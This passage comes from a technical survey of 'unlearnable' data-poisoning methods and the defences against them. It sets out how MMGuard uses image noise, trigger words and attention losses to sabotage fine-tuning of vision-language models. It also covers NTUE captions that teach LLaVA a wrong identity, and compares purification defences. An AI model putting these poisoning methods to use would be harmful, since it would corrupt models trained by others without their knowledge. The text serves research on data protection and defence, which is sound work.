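The two ResNets learned almost nothing from fine-tuning. With MEM-3, the ResNet-50's median rank was 74, compared with 77 before fine-tuning on the new names. The poison failed on the ViT-B/32. A trainer who can choose among released models would pick that one, which also has the best accuracy on clean data.

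Liu and colleagues suggest that differences in architecture and starting weights may explain the failure. Architecture can't fully explain it, because a ViT-B/32 trained from scratch on MEM's Flickr30k pairs performed very badly. The pretrained weights seem to matter more, and pretrained image classifiers also resist several other poisons.

The study is also an odd test of the argument for MEM, because all the photographs of one person share a name, which therefore works as a class label. Each class has nearly 300 photographs on average. These captions are not scattered, so image noise alone might have worked as well. The study includes no run with error-minimising noise to check this.

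### From matching captions to predicting words

CLIP can rank captions but cannot write one. A large vision-language model, such as LLaVA or Qwen3-VL, takes an image and a question and writes an answer. An image encoder turns the picture into a series of vectors, which a language model reads along with the words of the question. Fine-tuning lowers the loss on each word of the correct answer $y$, given the image $x$, the question $t$ and the words before it:

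$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{j}\log p_\theta\big(y_j\mid y_{<j},\,x,\,t\big)$$

A poison has to corrupt something different when a model is trained on next-word prediction instead of contrastive matching. MEM makes it easy to match an image with its caption. In a batch of 128, the noise and prefix only have to distinguish the right caption from 127 others, and their meaning doesn't matter. Next-word prediction involves no comparison with other captions, so the noise has to make the model produce the words of the answer, and the model can also predict those words in other ways.

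Suppose the answer is "two dogs", and the model gives "two" a probability of 0.3 and then "dogs" a probability of 0.8. The loss is $1.20+0.22=1.42$. Noise that raises the first probability to 0.95 lowers the loss to about 0.27. If the question was about pets, much of the 0.8 may come from the question and from language patterns the model has learned, rather than from the picture. The poison can do little to change those patterns.

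A poisoner can therefore either add a shortcut and hope that the model relies on it over what it has already learned, or change the words that the model learns to predict. Each of the two 2026 methods takes one of these approaches.

Earlier attacks on these models had narrower aims. *Shadowcast* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) introduced a targeted poisoning attack that uses image–text pairs that look consistent to a person to make a model answer ordinary prompts with wrong responses chosen by the attacker.

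### MMGuard: steering the model's attention

*To See is Not to Learn* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, May 2026) introduced MMGuard, which protects datasets of images, questions and answers against someone who fine-tunes a vision-language model on them. MMGuard adds noise to the image and a few ordinary words to the question, but leaves the answer unchanged. If the answer is treated as the label, the method is still clean-label, even though it changes the question.

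MMGuard takes its basic method from error-minimising noise and MEM. It uses PGD to find the noise within 8/255, passing gradients through a differentiable copy of the model's image processor, which resizes and rounds pixels. It uses HotFlip to shortlist words for the trigger, then checks them by running the model, partly because inserting a word can change how the tokenizer splits the words around it.

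Zhao and colleagues argue that this isn't enough for a pretrained model, which can keep processing the image and question as before. So they add a loss on the model's attention. When a language model produces a word, each attention head assigns a weight to every earlier token (a piece of text or a patch of the image). The weights add up to one and show where the model draws its information from.

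One version, Bridge Path Hijack (BPH), prescribes where attention should go. For a set of source tokens $S$ and target tokens $R$ it uses

$$\ell_{\text{mass}}(S,R)=\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k\in K}D_{\text{KL}}\big(U_R\,\|\,\bar A_k(S)\big).$$

$\bar A_k(S)$ is the average attention of the source tokens in layer $k$, $K$ is the set of layers, and $U_R$ spreads all attention evenly over the targets. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are. If the answer gives each of two trigger words an attention weight of 0.1, where the target is 0.5, the loss is $\log(0.5/0.1)\approx1.61$. Raising both weights to 0.4 lowers it to about 0.22. BPH adds up this loss for three routes:

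- from the trigger words to the image patches with the strongest noise;
- from the answer to the trigger words;
- from the answer to those noisy patches.

The other version, Contrastive Routing Shift (CRS), leaves the destination open. It compares the answer's attention on the clean pair with its attention on the poisoned pair, and rewards any difference:

$$\ell_{\text{CRS}}=-\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k\in K}D_{\text{KL}}\big(\bar A^{\text{clean}}_k\,\|\,\bar A^{\text{poisoned}}_k\big)$$

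The reasoning behind CRS is that a route prescribed on one model may not exist in another.

Either attention loss is added to the ordinary training loss, so that the poisoned pair is easy to fit and the model fits it by attending to the poison. To make the poison transfer, MMGuard sums the combined loss over several surrogates, in practice Qwen3-VL-4B and MiniCPM-V-4. In each round, the poisoner fine-tunes the surrogates for a few steps on the current poisoned data, updates the noise and the trigger words, and discards the fine-tuning. The "MAX" variants raise the training loss instead of lowering it and leave the attention loss unchanged.

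Zhao and colleagues prove that if the attention loss from the answer to the poison is at most $\eta$, attention on the poisoned and clean inputs must differ by at least $1-\sqrt{\eta/2}$ on a scale from 0 to 1. With the 0.22 above, that minimum is about 0.67. For trigger words this is nearly true by definition, because the words are absent from a clean question and attention must go elsewhere. For noisy patches, the proof treats the target set as empty on the clean image because no patch contains noise. But the same patches are still in the image, so a model that has learned to attend to the sky, for example, can still do so. The theorem also bounds only the change in attention, not any decline in the answers.

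### What MMGuard costs the trainer

Zhao and colleagues tested nine open models on six question-answering datasets. They used Qwen3-VL-4B both to craft the poison and as a target, to represent a poisoner who knows the trainer's model. Three other Qwen models represented partial knowledge, and five models from other families represented the realistic case.

The poison worked best when the poisoner knew the model. Accuracy after fine-tuning was then often no higher than before it. The effect was much smaller on models the poisoner did not know. The table gives percentage accuracy on VQA-RAD, a set of questions about medical scans.

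| Model | Before fine-tuning | Clean data | Noise and trigger, no attention loss | BPH | CRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (11B) | 0.0 | 58.8 | 55.4 | 52.1 | 51.2 |
| LLaVA 1.5 (7B) | 37.5 | 52.1 | 48.8 | 46.2 | 45.8 |
| InternVL 3.5 (8B) | 53.9 | 59.2 | 55.9 | 55.4 | 56.1 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 7.3 | 52.0 | 50.1 | 47.5 | 47.0 |
| GLM 4.1V (9B) | 0.0 | 58.9 | 52.3 | 52.1 | 52.1 |

BPH lowers accuracy by an average of 5.5 points, compared with 3.7 for the noise and trigger without the attention loss. Most drops on the other five datasets are between about three and eight points. Training on the supposedly unlearnable data still raises Llama's accuracy from 0% to 52.1%, which is 89% of the gain from clean data. InternVL gains little even from clean data, and it loses most of that gain when trained on the unlearnable data.

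Part of the models' improvement probably comes just from learning the answer format. Except on the multiple-choice sets, an answer scores only if it matches an accepted one after some text cleanup, so a model that replies in full sentences can score zero even when its answers are correct. The poisoning leaves the answers in the data unaltered, so a model trained on that data can still learn how short its answers should be.

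The differences are small enough for chance to matter. A score near 50% has a standard error of about 2.4 points on VQA-RAD, which has 451 test questions, and about four points on RealWorldQA, which has 153 everyday scenes. On RealWorldQA, image noise alone raised Llama's accuracy by 4.8 points, as large a change as most of the drops credited to MMGuard. The effect is still believable because Zhao and colleagues report a drop for every MMGuard variant on every unfamiliar model and dataset.

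The training losses also fit the intended mechanism. BPH and CRS made the trainer's loss lower than in clean fine-tuning, often by a factor of ten to a hundred, while accuracy on clean questions fell. The MAX variants kept the loss high and did about as much harm.

The trainer's choice of fine-tuning method made little difference. Zhao and colleagues tried eight methods, and accuracy stayed below the clean result with all of them. The methods ranged from updating every weight to training only the layer that connects the image encoder to the language model, and included several forms of LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

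In an ablation, removing the image noise weakened the protection more than removing the trigger words did. This lower dependence on the trigger words would help an owner whose text gets rewritten. MEM's noise, by contrast, is useless without its prefix.

The protection makes the owner's data less readable. Three members of the research team and three language models rated 60 poisoned pairs on a scale from 1 to 3. With BPH, the score for naturalness fell from 2.86 to 2.00 for the text and from 3.00 to 2.52 for the image. The score for how well a person could answer the question fell from 2.73 to 2.33. Generating the poison took roughly three seconds per training pair on four A100 data-centre cards, so the method is more practical for a company than for a person with a laptop.

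### Defences against MMGuard

A trainer who knows about MMGuard can process the data before training. Zhao and colleagues tested this on RealWorldQA, VQA-RAD and DocVQA, a set of questions about scanned documents. They compared each model trained on poisoned data with one trained on clean data processed the same way, so that a drop in performance caused by the processing didn't count as protection.

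Simple transformations gave little protection, and models trained on poisoned data still scored up to 11 points below their clean counterparts after JPEG compression, blurring, or tidying punctuation and capitalization. Changing the images helped more than tidying the text, because tidying leaves trigger words intact.

Purification worked much better. Cleaning the images with methods built to remove protective noise narrowed the gap to about four points. These methods included DiffPure, which adds random noise and then removes it with a diffusion model. Using a language model, Qwen3-8B, to paraphrase or normalise the questions left gaps of three to eight points. Combining a compression-based method called ISS for the images with normalisation for the text brought the gap below four points on all three datasets.

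Zhao and colleagues count this as robustness because the protection rarely disappears altogether and purification takes computing time. That reading is generous, since a gap under four points is hard to distinguish from zero on test sets of 153 to 451 questions, and anyone who can fine-tune an eight-billion-parameter model can easily use one to rewrite questions. They are more cautious in their limitations section, where they list strong purification as a problem for future work.

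Adversarial training is a poor defence for the trainer. It lowered accuracy on clean data by about 28 points on RealWorldQA and 20 on DocVQA. On RealWorldQA it closed the gap between poisoned and clean data, but the model was nearly 18 points worse than one fine-tuned normally on the poisoned data. On DocVQA, a model trained adversarially on BPH data was about 17 points below its clean counterpart, so the defence increased the poison's effect.

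The last test varied the share of poisoned pairs in the fine-tuning data from 0% to 100%. Accuracy stayed below that of fully clean fine-tuning at nearly every share, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that diluting the poison with clean pairs doesn't remove its effect. But they don't report results for a model fine-tuned on only the clean pairs from each mix, so some of the drop may come from having fewer clean pairs. On four of the six datasets, accuracy didn't fall steadily as the share of poison rose.

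### Fluent captions with another person's name

*The Pen Is Mightier Than the Pixel* (Yi, Zong and colleagues, November 2026) introduces the Natural Textual Unlearnable Example (NTUE), which poisons only the caption and adds no noise to the image. A language model rewrites the captions for photographs of one person so that they mention another person but still read naturally. The caption names both people in the "ambiguity" form and only the other person in the "decoupling" form, so that photographs of Donald Trump carry captions about Joe Biden.

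The decoupling form is not clean-label poisoning as defined here, because its captions mislabel the images. Yi and colleagues describe the captions as factually accurate, but even a true sentence about Biden is a wrong label for a photograph of Trump, and a model that learns to predict it learns the wrong name. The attack is also targeted, since it aims to stop a model from recognising one person.

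The experiments mixed between 5 and 100 poisoned photographs of Trump into a general set of captioned images, fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 7B on the mixture, and asked it to identify him in 200 test photographs. The table gives the percentage it got right.

| Fine-tuning pairs | 100 | 50 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 97.0 | 96.5 | 96.5 | 87.5 | 70.0 |
| Targeted adversarial poisoning | 98.5 | 97.5 | 85.5 | 64.0 | 54.0 |
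| Error-minimising noise | 95.0 | 97.0 | 90.0 | 81.0 | – |
| MEM | 98.0 | 96.0 | 83.0 | 70.0 | 72.0 |
| NTUE, both names | 93.5 | 94.5 | 91.0 | 84.0 | 63.0 |
| NTUE, other name only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 22.5 | 27.0 |
| NTUE, other name only, plus image noise | 81.5 | 63.5 | 54.5 | 41.5 | 18.0 |

The older poisons fail, because the more poisoned photographs the model sees, the better it recognises Trump. With 100 of them it does as well as with clean ones. The model learns his name despite the noise because the captions still contain it. MEM also changes the caption, but it fares no better because its prefix leaves the true caption in place. Captions that name both people have the same weakness.

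Removing the true name is the only method that works reliably, and it works completely with 20 photographs. That is an impressive result for an owner, but it mostly shows that a model learns from the content of its captions.

Combining false captions with image noise makes the poisoning less effective than false captions alone, except with five photographs. This is likely because the model associates the false name with the noise, or with the face as altered by the noise, and so doesn't link the clean face to that name at test time. Unlike in availability poisoning, the poisoner here wants the model to learn the picture but associate it with the wrong name.

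Tests on other celebrities showed the same pattern. Across eleven pairs of names, with 70 poisoned photographs each, the decoupling form reduced recognition to 0% in ten. In the other pair, Brad Pitt with Sandra Bullock's name, recognition was 51.1%. Image noise with true captions left recognition at or near 100% for everybody, even Tom Hanks, whom the comparison model recognised only 46.7% of the time. Combining noise with false names produced recognition rates from 0% to 97.8%.

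Public figures are convenient but unrealistic test subjects, because the web has many photographs of them with true captions and the experiments don't mix such photographs in with the poisoned ones. A private person could poison a much larger share of their own pictures, but would have to publish them all under someone else's name.

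## 2022–2026: Defences tested against image poisons

Contrastive training protects against most label-based poisons, but not against Contrastive Poisoning (CP) or the combined poisons that followed it. A trainer who has only the poisoned images can still change how the model learns from them, or clean them first. He et al. (2022), who introduced CP, tested both approaches. They trained SimCLR with a ResNet-18 on fully poisoned CIFAR-10, using one defence at a time. The table gives the accuracy in per cent, followed by the share of the lost accuracy that each defence recovered. Training on clean images gives 91.8% accuracy.

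| Defence | Sample-wise CP | Share recovered | Class-wise CP | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9 | – | 68.9 | – |
| Cutout | 47.7 | 6 | 75.0 | 27 |
| Blur, 3 by 3 pixels | 47.8 | 6 | 87.9 | 83 |
| Blur, 15 by 15 pixels | 59.7 | 32 | 62.0 | below zero |
| Weak random noise | 54.1 | 20 | 90.3 | 93 |
| Strong random noise | 73.6 | 61 | 73.6 | 21 |
| Adversarial training | 79.3 | 73 | 82.3 | 59 |
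| Matrix completion | 85.6 | 87 | 88.2 | 84 |

Cutout, which blanks out a 16-by-16 square of each image, barely helps against sample-wise CP. Only adversarial training and matrix completion work well against both forms.

### Adversarial training without labels

Adversarial training can use the matching task in place of classification. In the basic form, the trainer solves

$$\min_{f}\ \mathbb{E}\ \max_{\|\eta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}}\big(f;\{x_i+\delta_i+\eta_i\}\big),$$

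where $\delta_i$ is the poison already in the image and $\eta_i$ is further noise, which the trainer chooses to make matching as hard as possible. If the trainer uses the poisoner's budget, one of the changes the encoder has to withstand is $\eta_i=-\delta_i$, which restores the clean image. An encoder that withstands all of them must therefore treat the clean image much like the poisoned one.

He et al. used AdvCL, a 2021 adversarial training method that also uses the fine detail of each image and artificial labels. They write in their introduction that adversarial training cannot defend against contrastive poisoning (CP), but this understates their result, since AdvCL recovered 73% of the lost accuracy.

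They did not run the defences on clean images, so the table can't separate poison that got through from harm done by the defence itself. In the case of adversarial training, much of the remaining gap is probably the defence's own doing. When Wang and colleagues applied contrastive adversarial training to their own poisons and to TUE, SimCLR's accuracy always ended between 77.5% and 80.9%, however low it had been before. (They also call their method AdvCL, but cite a different one from 2020.)

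### Matrix completion

He and colleagues devised the other successful defence themselves. It treats an image as a table of numbers with some entries missing, and works as a data augmentation:

1. The trainer drops each pixel with probability 0.25. A CIFAR image has 1,024 pixels, so about 256 disappear.
2. A singular value decomposition splits what is left into layers. Each layer is one pattern down the columns multiplied by one pattern along the rows, and its singular value gives its strength.
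3. The trainer discards the weaker half of the layers and rebuilds the image from the rest.

For one colour channel with 32 rows and 32 columns, this amounts to

$$\hat X=\frac{1}{0.75}\sum_{i=1}^{16}s_i\,u_i v_i^{\top},$$

where $s_1\ge s_2\ge\dots$ are the singular values, $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the column and row patterns, and the factor in front makes up for the missing pixels.

Neighbouring rows of a photograph look alike, so a few strong layers contain most of the picture. Fine, irregular noise spreads over many layers, including the discarded ones. The random gaps probably help too, because they change the noise from one view to the next, whereas sample-wise CP depends on the encoder recognising the same noise in both views.

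Matrix completion needs no clean images and no second network, and it beats adversarial training by six points on sample-wise CP. But the evidence is a single experiment with one dataset, one network and one contrastive algorithm. Matrix completion is also an augmentation, and CP already sends gradients through augmentations, so a poisoner who expected this defence could include it when making the poison. He and colleagues didn't test such an attack.

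### Why weak noise removes the class-wise poison

Adding weak random noise, with a standard deviation of 8/255, removes nearly all of the effect of class-wise CP but leaves most of the effect of sample-wise CP. He et al. note this difference but don't test what causes it.

The class pattern is still detectable under the random noise. A CIFAR image has 3,072 colour values, and random noise largely averages out over that many. If a class pattern used the full budget everywhere, a detector matched to it would produce a signal about $\sqrt{3072}\approx 55$ times the noise level. The noise must therefore be making the model less likely to learn the pattern.

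One likely reason is that the pattern is so fine. Class-wise CP looks like a chessboard, and a 3-by-3 blur, which averages neighbouring pixels, also removes most of its effect but does almost nothing to sample-wise CP. The first layers of a convolutional network process small patches, where there are few values to average over.

A class pattern is also less useful to the encoder because it doesn't distinguish images of the same class. An encoder that relies on it can still lower its loss by learning from the pictures. Sample-wise noise alone can identify an image, so extracting it from the random noise lowers the loss more. This explanation fits the figures, but nobody has tested it, for example by giving the class patterns a coarser texture.

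Under strong random noise, with eight times the standard deviation, accuracy is 73.6% with both poisons. At that strength, the damage to the pictures is probably what limits accuracy.

### Compression, greyscale and strong augmentation

Researchers next tried image processing that takes little compute. With Image Shortcut Squeezing (ISS), from 2023, the trainer can convert images to greyscale, compress them as JPEGs or reduce the number of colour levels. UEraser, from the same year, makes strongly augmented versions of each training image and trains on those with the highest loss, so that the network can't rely on a pattern that only some augmentations preserve.

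Greyscale and JPEG compression were first used as defences against label-based poisons, and can be very effective against them. *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Security* (Jiang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) reports that supervised training on images with error-minimising noise gives 21.2% accuracy without a defence and 93.0% with greyscale. This noise consists mostly of smooth colour changes, which greyscale suppresses. JPEG discards fine detail, so it suits finer-grained poisons.

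Wang and colleagues then tested these defences against their own attacks, AUE and AAP, and against TUE made with SimCLR. They also tested AVATAR, a defence that cleans images with a diffusion model. The figures are percentage accuracies on CIFAR-10.

| Training and defence | AUE | Targeted AAP | Untargeted AAP | TUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, none | 18.9 | 9.2 | 29.7 | 10.6 |
| Supervised, greyscale | 18.2 | 9.1 | 23.8 | 28.0 |
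| Supervised, JPEG | 84.9 | 84.3 | 84.0 | 82.1 |
| Supervised, UEraser (strongest version) | 72.8 | 79.5 | 85.8 | 93.2 |
| Supervised, adversarial training | 83.8 | 81.6 | 79.6 | 81.7 |
| Supervised, AVATAR | 85.0 | 88.0 | 86.6 | 83.2 |
| SimCLR, none | 52.4 | 39.1 | 32.3 | 48.1 |
| SimCLR, Cutout | 51.8 | 37.9 | 31.8 | 49.6 |
| SimCLR, random noise | 60.5 | 62.4 | 48.0 | 70.0 |
| SimCLR, slight blur | 69.1 | 76.7 | 78.9 | 79.3 |
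| SimCLR, adversarial training | 80.9 | 78.4 | 77.5 | 80.1 |
| SimCLR, AVATAR | 83.1 | 80.8 | 79.9 | 83.0 |

JPEG compression raises supervised accuracy above 82% on all four poisons. In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, a network trained on clean but JPEG-compressed images reached only 85.4%. Compression therefore removes nearly all of the poison's effect, and most of the remaining loss in accuracy comes from compressing the images so heavily.

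Greyscale fails as a defence. This is expected for AUE, whose noise already has to withstand strong greyscale augmentation. TUE's class patterns lack this protection, and UEraser's augmentations restore accuracy after TUE poisoning to 93.2%, close to the 95.5% reached with clean data. AUE and targeted AAP resist UEraser better, presumably because they were generated with strong augmentations.

Blur raises SimCLR's accuracy on TUE from 48.1% to 79.3%, but a similar blur in He and colleagues' experiment changed accuracy on sample-wise CP, another contrastive poison, by only three points. TUE's mixture of class-wise and image-specific patterns is evidently more fragile.

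Without a defence, untargeted AAP was the strongest of these attacks on CIFAR-10, with a worst case across training methods of 35.5%. If the trainer may also use any defence in the table that needs no clean images, the worst case rises to 85.8%, compared with 84.9% for AUE, 84.3% for targeted AAP and 93.2% for TUE. The large differences between AUE and the two AAP attacks nearly disappear, so an owner choosing among these three could reasonably decide on computing time instead.

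### Purification with a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into images by removing a little noise at a time. To purify a poisoned image, the trainer first adds enough random noise to submerge the poison, then has the model remove all of it. After $t$ steps of adding noise, the image is

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,(x+\delta)+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as $t$ grows. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, the usual budget is about 0.06. At $\bar\alpha_t=0.9$ the random noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, five times the largest poison value. Too little noise lets the poison through, and too much wipes out the picture, so the model invents a new one.

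Jiang and colleagues soften this trade-off with several light rounds of purification instead of one heavy round, and with two conditions on the denoising. At every step they shift the model's prediction by

$$-\sigma_t^2\big(\lambda_1\nabla D_{\text{pixel}}+\lambda_2\nabla D_{\text{perceptual}}\big).$$

$D_{\text{pixel}}$ is the squared pixel difference between the image in progress and an equally noisy copy of the poisoned one. $D_{\text{perceptual}}$ compares the same two images using a neural network's features. The $\lambda$s set the strength of the conditions, and $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the denoising step. The trainer doesn't have the clean image, but the poisoned one looks almost the same, so keeping the result close to it preserves the content.

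In the ablation on error-minimising noise, adding the conditions, which steer diffusion towards the image being cleaned, raised accuracy from 91.9% to 93.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 69.7% to 70.9% on CIFAR-100. Steering towards a poisoned image could bring the poison back, but it did no net harm in these tests. Plain diffusion accounted for most of the recovered accuracy.

Jiang and colleagues, who call the results "learnable examples", were the first to purify both label-based poisons and poisons aimed at contrastive training. On CIFAR-10 with CP, purification raised accuracy from 44.9% to 86.6% for SimCLR, from 55.1% to 86.0% for MoCo and from 59.6% to 85.7% for BYOL. On CIFAR-100, all three reached about 57%, compared with 64% to 65% on clean images. The undefended CIFAR-100 figures are identical to those He and colleagues gave for class-wise CP, so the CIFAR-100 test probably used that version,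 which is easier to remove.

For SimCLR, the method recovers about 89% of the accuracy lost to He and colleagues' poison. Jiang and colleagues compare their 86.6% with adversarial training, Cutout and random noise, and describe the margins as big. They leave out matrix completion, which reached 85.6% without any clean images.

Jiang and colleagues' own method used 10,000 clean, unlabelled images, in addition to a diffusion model already trained on another dataset. A trainer could instead learn from the 10,000 images directly. In He and colleagues' experiments, SimCLR reached 78.6% accuracy when trained on a clean fifth of CIFAR-10, which is also 10,000 images, so purification adds about eight points over that alternative. However, Jiang and colleagues' clean images were CIFAR-10's test set, on which they then measured accuracy. The diffusion model was not given labels, but it may have made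 the training images more like the test images, so a separate set would have been safer.

They also purified Pets images poisoned with Unlearnable Clusters and then trained SimCLR on them. Purification raised accuracy from 17.9% to 46.0% for the version with an ImageNet surrogate and from 26.1% to 47.5% for the CLIP version, compared with 48.3% on clean images. The undefended figures are useful because *Unlearnable Clusters* shows its SimCLR result only in a plot.

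A trainer will often have clean images from a dataset other than the poisoned one. Jiang and colleagues simulated this by training a diffusion model on one dataset and using it to purify another. They tested it on error-minimising noise and the synthetic clustered noise of Yu and colleagues, using supervised training in both cases.

| Images to purify | Diffusion model trained on | Error-minimising noise | Synthetic clustered noise |
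|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No purification | 21.2 | 15.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 92.1 | 89.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 89.3 | 85.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | No purification | 14.8 | 4.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 66.9 | 66.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 52.9 | 54.1 |

A model trained only on pictures of house numbers could clean pictures of animals and vehicles well enough to train on, though it blurred them. This is a problem for owners, who can't poison every picture that a cleaning model might learn from. But the test didn't include CP, whose noise is finer and more complicated, so the result may not apply to it.

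### Purification with little or no clean data

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders*, need no clean images. A variational autoencoder compresses each image into a short code $z$ and rebuilds it as $\hat x$. It trains on the poisoned images themselves, with the loss

$$\|x-\hat x\|_2^2+\lambda\,\max\big(\mathrm{KLD}(z,\mathcal{N}(0,I)),\ \text{target}\big).$$

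The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalizes codes that deviate from a standard normal distribution, which limits how much information they can hold. The target sets the level at which this penalty stops falling.

Their theory explains why the poison should be removed first. Suppose a feature has different averages for dogs and cats, each $\delta$ from their midpoint, with a spread of $\sigma$ around each average, and let $r=\delta/\sigma$. The feature's divergence from a bell curve grows with $r$ and lies between $\tfrac12\ln(1+r^2)-\ln 2$ and $\tfrac12\ln(1+r^2)$. For $r=3$, that is between 0.46 and 1.15. A strong label-based poison has a large $r$ by design, because tight, distant clusters make it a good shortcut. A tight limit on the code therefore distorts the poison more than the less clearly separated features of a real picture.

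The full method, D-VAE, adds a second decoder that reconstructs the perturbation from the code and a learned vector for the image's class. The trainer subtracts this reconstruction from the image, trains a second D-VAE on the results, and keeps the images it rebuilds. Yu, Wang and colleagues report that D-VAE raised the best accuracy for such defences from 84% to 90% on CIFAR-10 and from 64% to 75% on a hundred-class subset of ImageNet. In *BridgePure*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2024) later tested D-VAE against nine label-based poisons on CIFAR-10 and measured accuracies of 83.1% to 90.2%.

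Both the theory and the class vectors rely on noise that predicts the label. Sample-wise CP noise doesn't cluster by class, so neither gives much reason to expect D-VAE to remove it.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *ECLIPSE*, return to diffusion but use far fewer clean images:

1. The trainer takes clean images equal to 4% of the training set, 2,000 for CIFAR-10, adds four more copies of each, and trains a diffusion model on them from scratch.
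2. The model purifies the poisoned images with a moderate amount of noise.
3. The trainer turns each purified image grey with probability 0.4 and adds a little more random noise.

The last step is included because smooth, low-frequency poisons survive the moderate noise. Accuracy on error-minimising noise was 27.5% with diffusion alone and 82.8% with all three steps.

In the same comparison, AVATAR scores only 27.5% on error-minimising noise, although Jiang and colleagues list it at 91.0%. Its figures in *ECLIPSE* match those for ECLIPSE's own diffusion step to two decimal places on every poison that appears in both tables, so it was evidently trained on the same 2,000 images. AVATAR normally trains on all 50,000 clean originals, and the drop shows how much its high reported results depend on them. A trainer who had those originals would have no use for the poisoned set.

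Wang, Hu and colleagues also prove that adding noise never increases the divergence between the poisoned images and the clean ones. This gives little reassurance, because it holds for any two sets of images. Enough noise would also make dogs and cats indistinguishable, and the theorem doesn't show that noise removes the poison before it destroys the image content.

Averaged over nine poisons on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 83.7% with ECLIPSE, 79.5% with JPEG and 75.6% with adversarial training. On ImageNet, ECLIPSE was barely better than JPEG. With a ResNet-18, average accuracy over three poisons and clean data was 62.1% for ECLIPSE and 61.9% for JPEG, which, unlike ECLIPSE, needs neither clean images nor a diffusion model. All of these tests used supervised training on label-based poisons. ECLIPSE was not tested on CP, TUE, AUE or AAP, and its inventors say that it is less effective against blurs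 such as CUDA, which are not limited by a perturbation budget.

### Learning to reverse the poisoning tool

BridgePure instead assumes that the owner poisons photographs with a public tool, which the trainer can also use. The trainer collects a few hundred clean images like the owner's, perhaps pictures from before the owner started using the tool, and runs them through it to get a clean and a poisoned version of each.

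The trainer uses these pairs to train a diffusion bridge, which starts from the poisoned image, rather than from random noise as an ordinary diffusion model does, and moves in small steps to its clean counterpart. The bridge doesn't have to cover the poison with noise first, so it keeps details that other purifiers blur. The trainer can then apply it to other poisoned images without having their originals.

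Wang, Lu and colleagues, including two of the inventors of AUE and AAP, tested the method on nine label-based poisons with supervised training. The table gives the range of accuracies across those poisons on CIFAR-10, where clean training reached 94.0%.

| Defence | Clean images used | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | None | 9.6 | 85.5 |
| D-VAE | None | 83.1 | 90.2 |
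| AVATAR | 50,000 | 87.9 | 91.4 |
| Jiang and colleagues | 10,000 | 58.6 | 92.1 |
| BridgePure | 500, with poisoned versions | 84.3 | 94.1 |
| BridgePure | 4,000, with poisoned versions | 92.9 | 93.9 |

With 4,000 pairs, BridgePure nearly restores the original dataset. Both very low figures come from the one-pixel shortcut, which changes a single pixel by far more than 8/255, so adversarial training does not prepare a model for it. On CIFAR-100, 500 pairs helped more than mixing 4,000 clean images into the training set.

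BridgePure also removed Unlearnable Clusters, which had seemed promising for owners who don't know the trainer's labels. With 500 pairs, accuracy on car pictures poisoned with the CLIP version rose from 10.9% to 42.7%, compared with 43.3% on clean ones.

The May 2025 version adds a test missing from most earlier purification work, in which Wang, Lu and colleagues trained SimCLR on purified CP, TUE and AUE data. They report that accuracy recovered significantly, but they plot it without giving numbers in the text, and they didn't test AAP. A few hundred pairs can undo much of the disruption from unlearnable data, which makes it hard to maintain the claim, in Li and colleagues' survey from the same year, that this disruption is often irrevocable.

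The threat is realistic for poison generators, because they apply the same trained network to every new image and are meant to serve many people. AAP is similarly exposed if an owner offers it as a service with a fixed classifier. But if an owner runs CP or AUE once on a finished dataset and publishes only the result, the trainer has nothing to query. Wang, Lu and colleagues suggest that services check who owns an image before poisoning it. This would help if the checks worked, but people would have to prove that they own their photographs.

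### What a defence costs the trainer

Trainers usually can't tell whether images are poisoned, so they may have to apply a defence even when the images are clean. The next table shows what each defence requires and how much it lowers the accuracy of a supervised ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10. The accuracy drop for greyscale comes from Jiang and colleagues, and the others come from Wang, Hu and colleagues. A dash means neither group measured the drop.

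| Defence | Clean images needed | Accuracy lost on clean data | Poisons it faced in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | None | 2.3 | Label-based, TUE, AUE, AAP |
| JPEG | None | 9.7 | Label-based, TUE, AUE, AAP |
| UEraser | None | – | Label-based, TUE, AUE, AAP |
| Adversarial training | None | 5.4 | Label-based, CP, TUE, AUE, AAP |
| Matrix completion | None | – | CP |
| D-VAE | None | – | Label-based |
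| AVATAR | 50,000 | – | Label-based, TUE, AUE, AAP |
| Jiang and colleagues | 10,000 | – | Label-based, CP, Unlearnable Clusters |
| ECLIPSE | 2,000 | 4.5 | Label-based |
| BridgePure | 500 to 4,000, plus the tool | – | Label-based, CP, TUE, AUE, Unlearnable Clusters |

If the data are clean, using JPEG compression sacrifices nearly ten points of accuracy, which is a large loss. A trainer with a few clean labelled images can avoid this loss by training once without a defence and checking the model's accuracy on those images. If the model does well, the training images need no cleaning.

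Adversarial training with ten PGD steps needs about eleven passes through the network for every update instead of one, and the trainer must repeat this for each new model. Purification also takes a lot of computation, but only once, and any training method can then use the purified images. Jiang and colleagues report that this saves about 70% of the training time.

*Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) sorts defences in much the same way. It describes preprocessing as computationally light but often ineffective against complex noise, training-time methods as computationally heavy and harmful to accuracy, and generative purification as effective but dependent on extra data. It also notes that most poisons target training from scratch, so their effect on pretrained models is largely unexplored. Other work from 2026 extends purification to poisoned image–question data. But the stated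 figures for CP, TUE, AUE and AAP under SimCLR date from 2022 to 2024 and come almost entirely from CIFAR images.

### Poisons built to survive a defence

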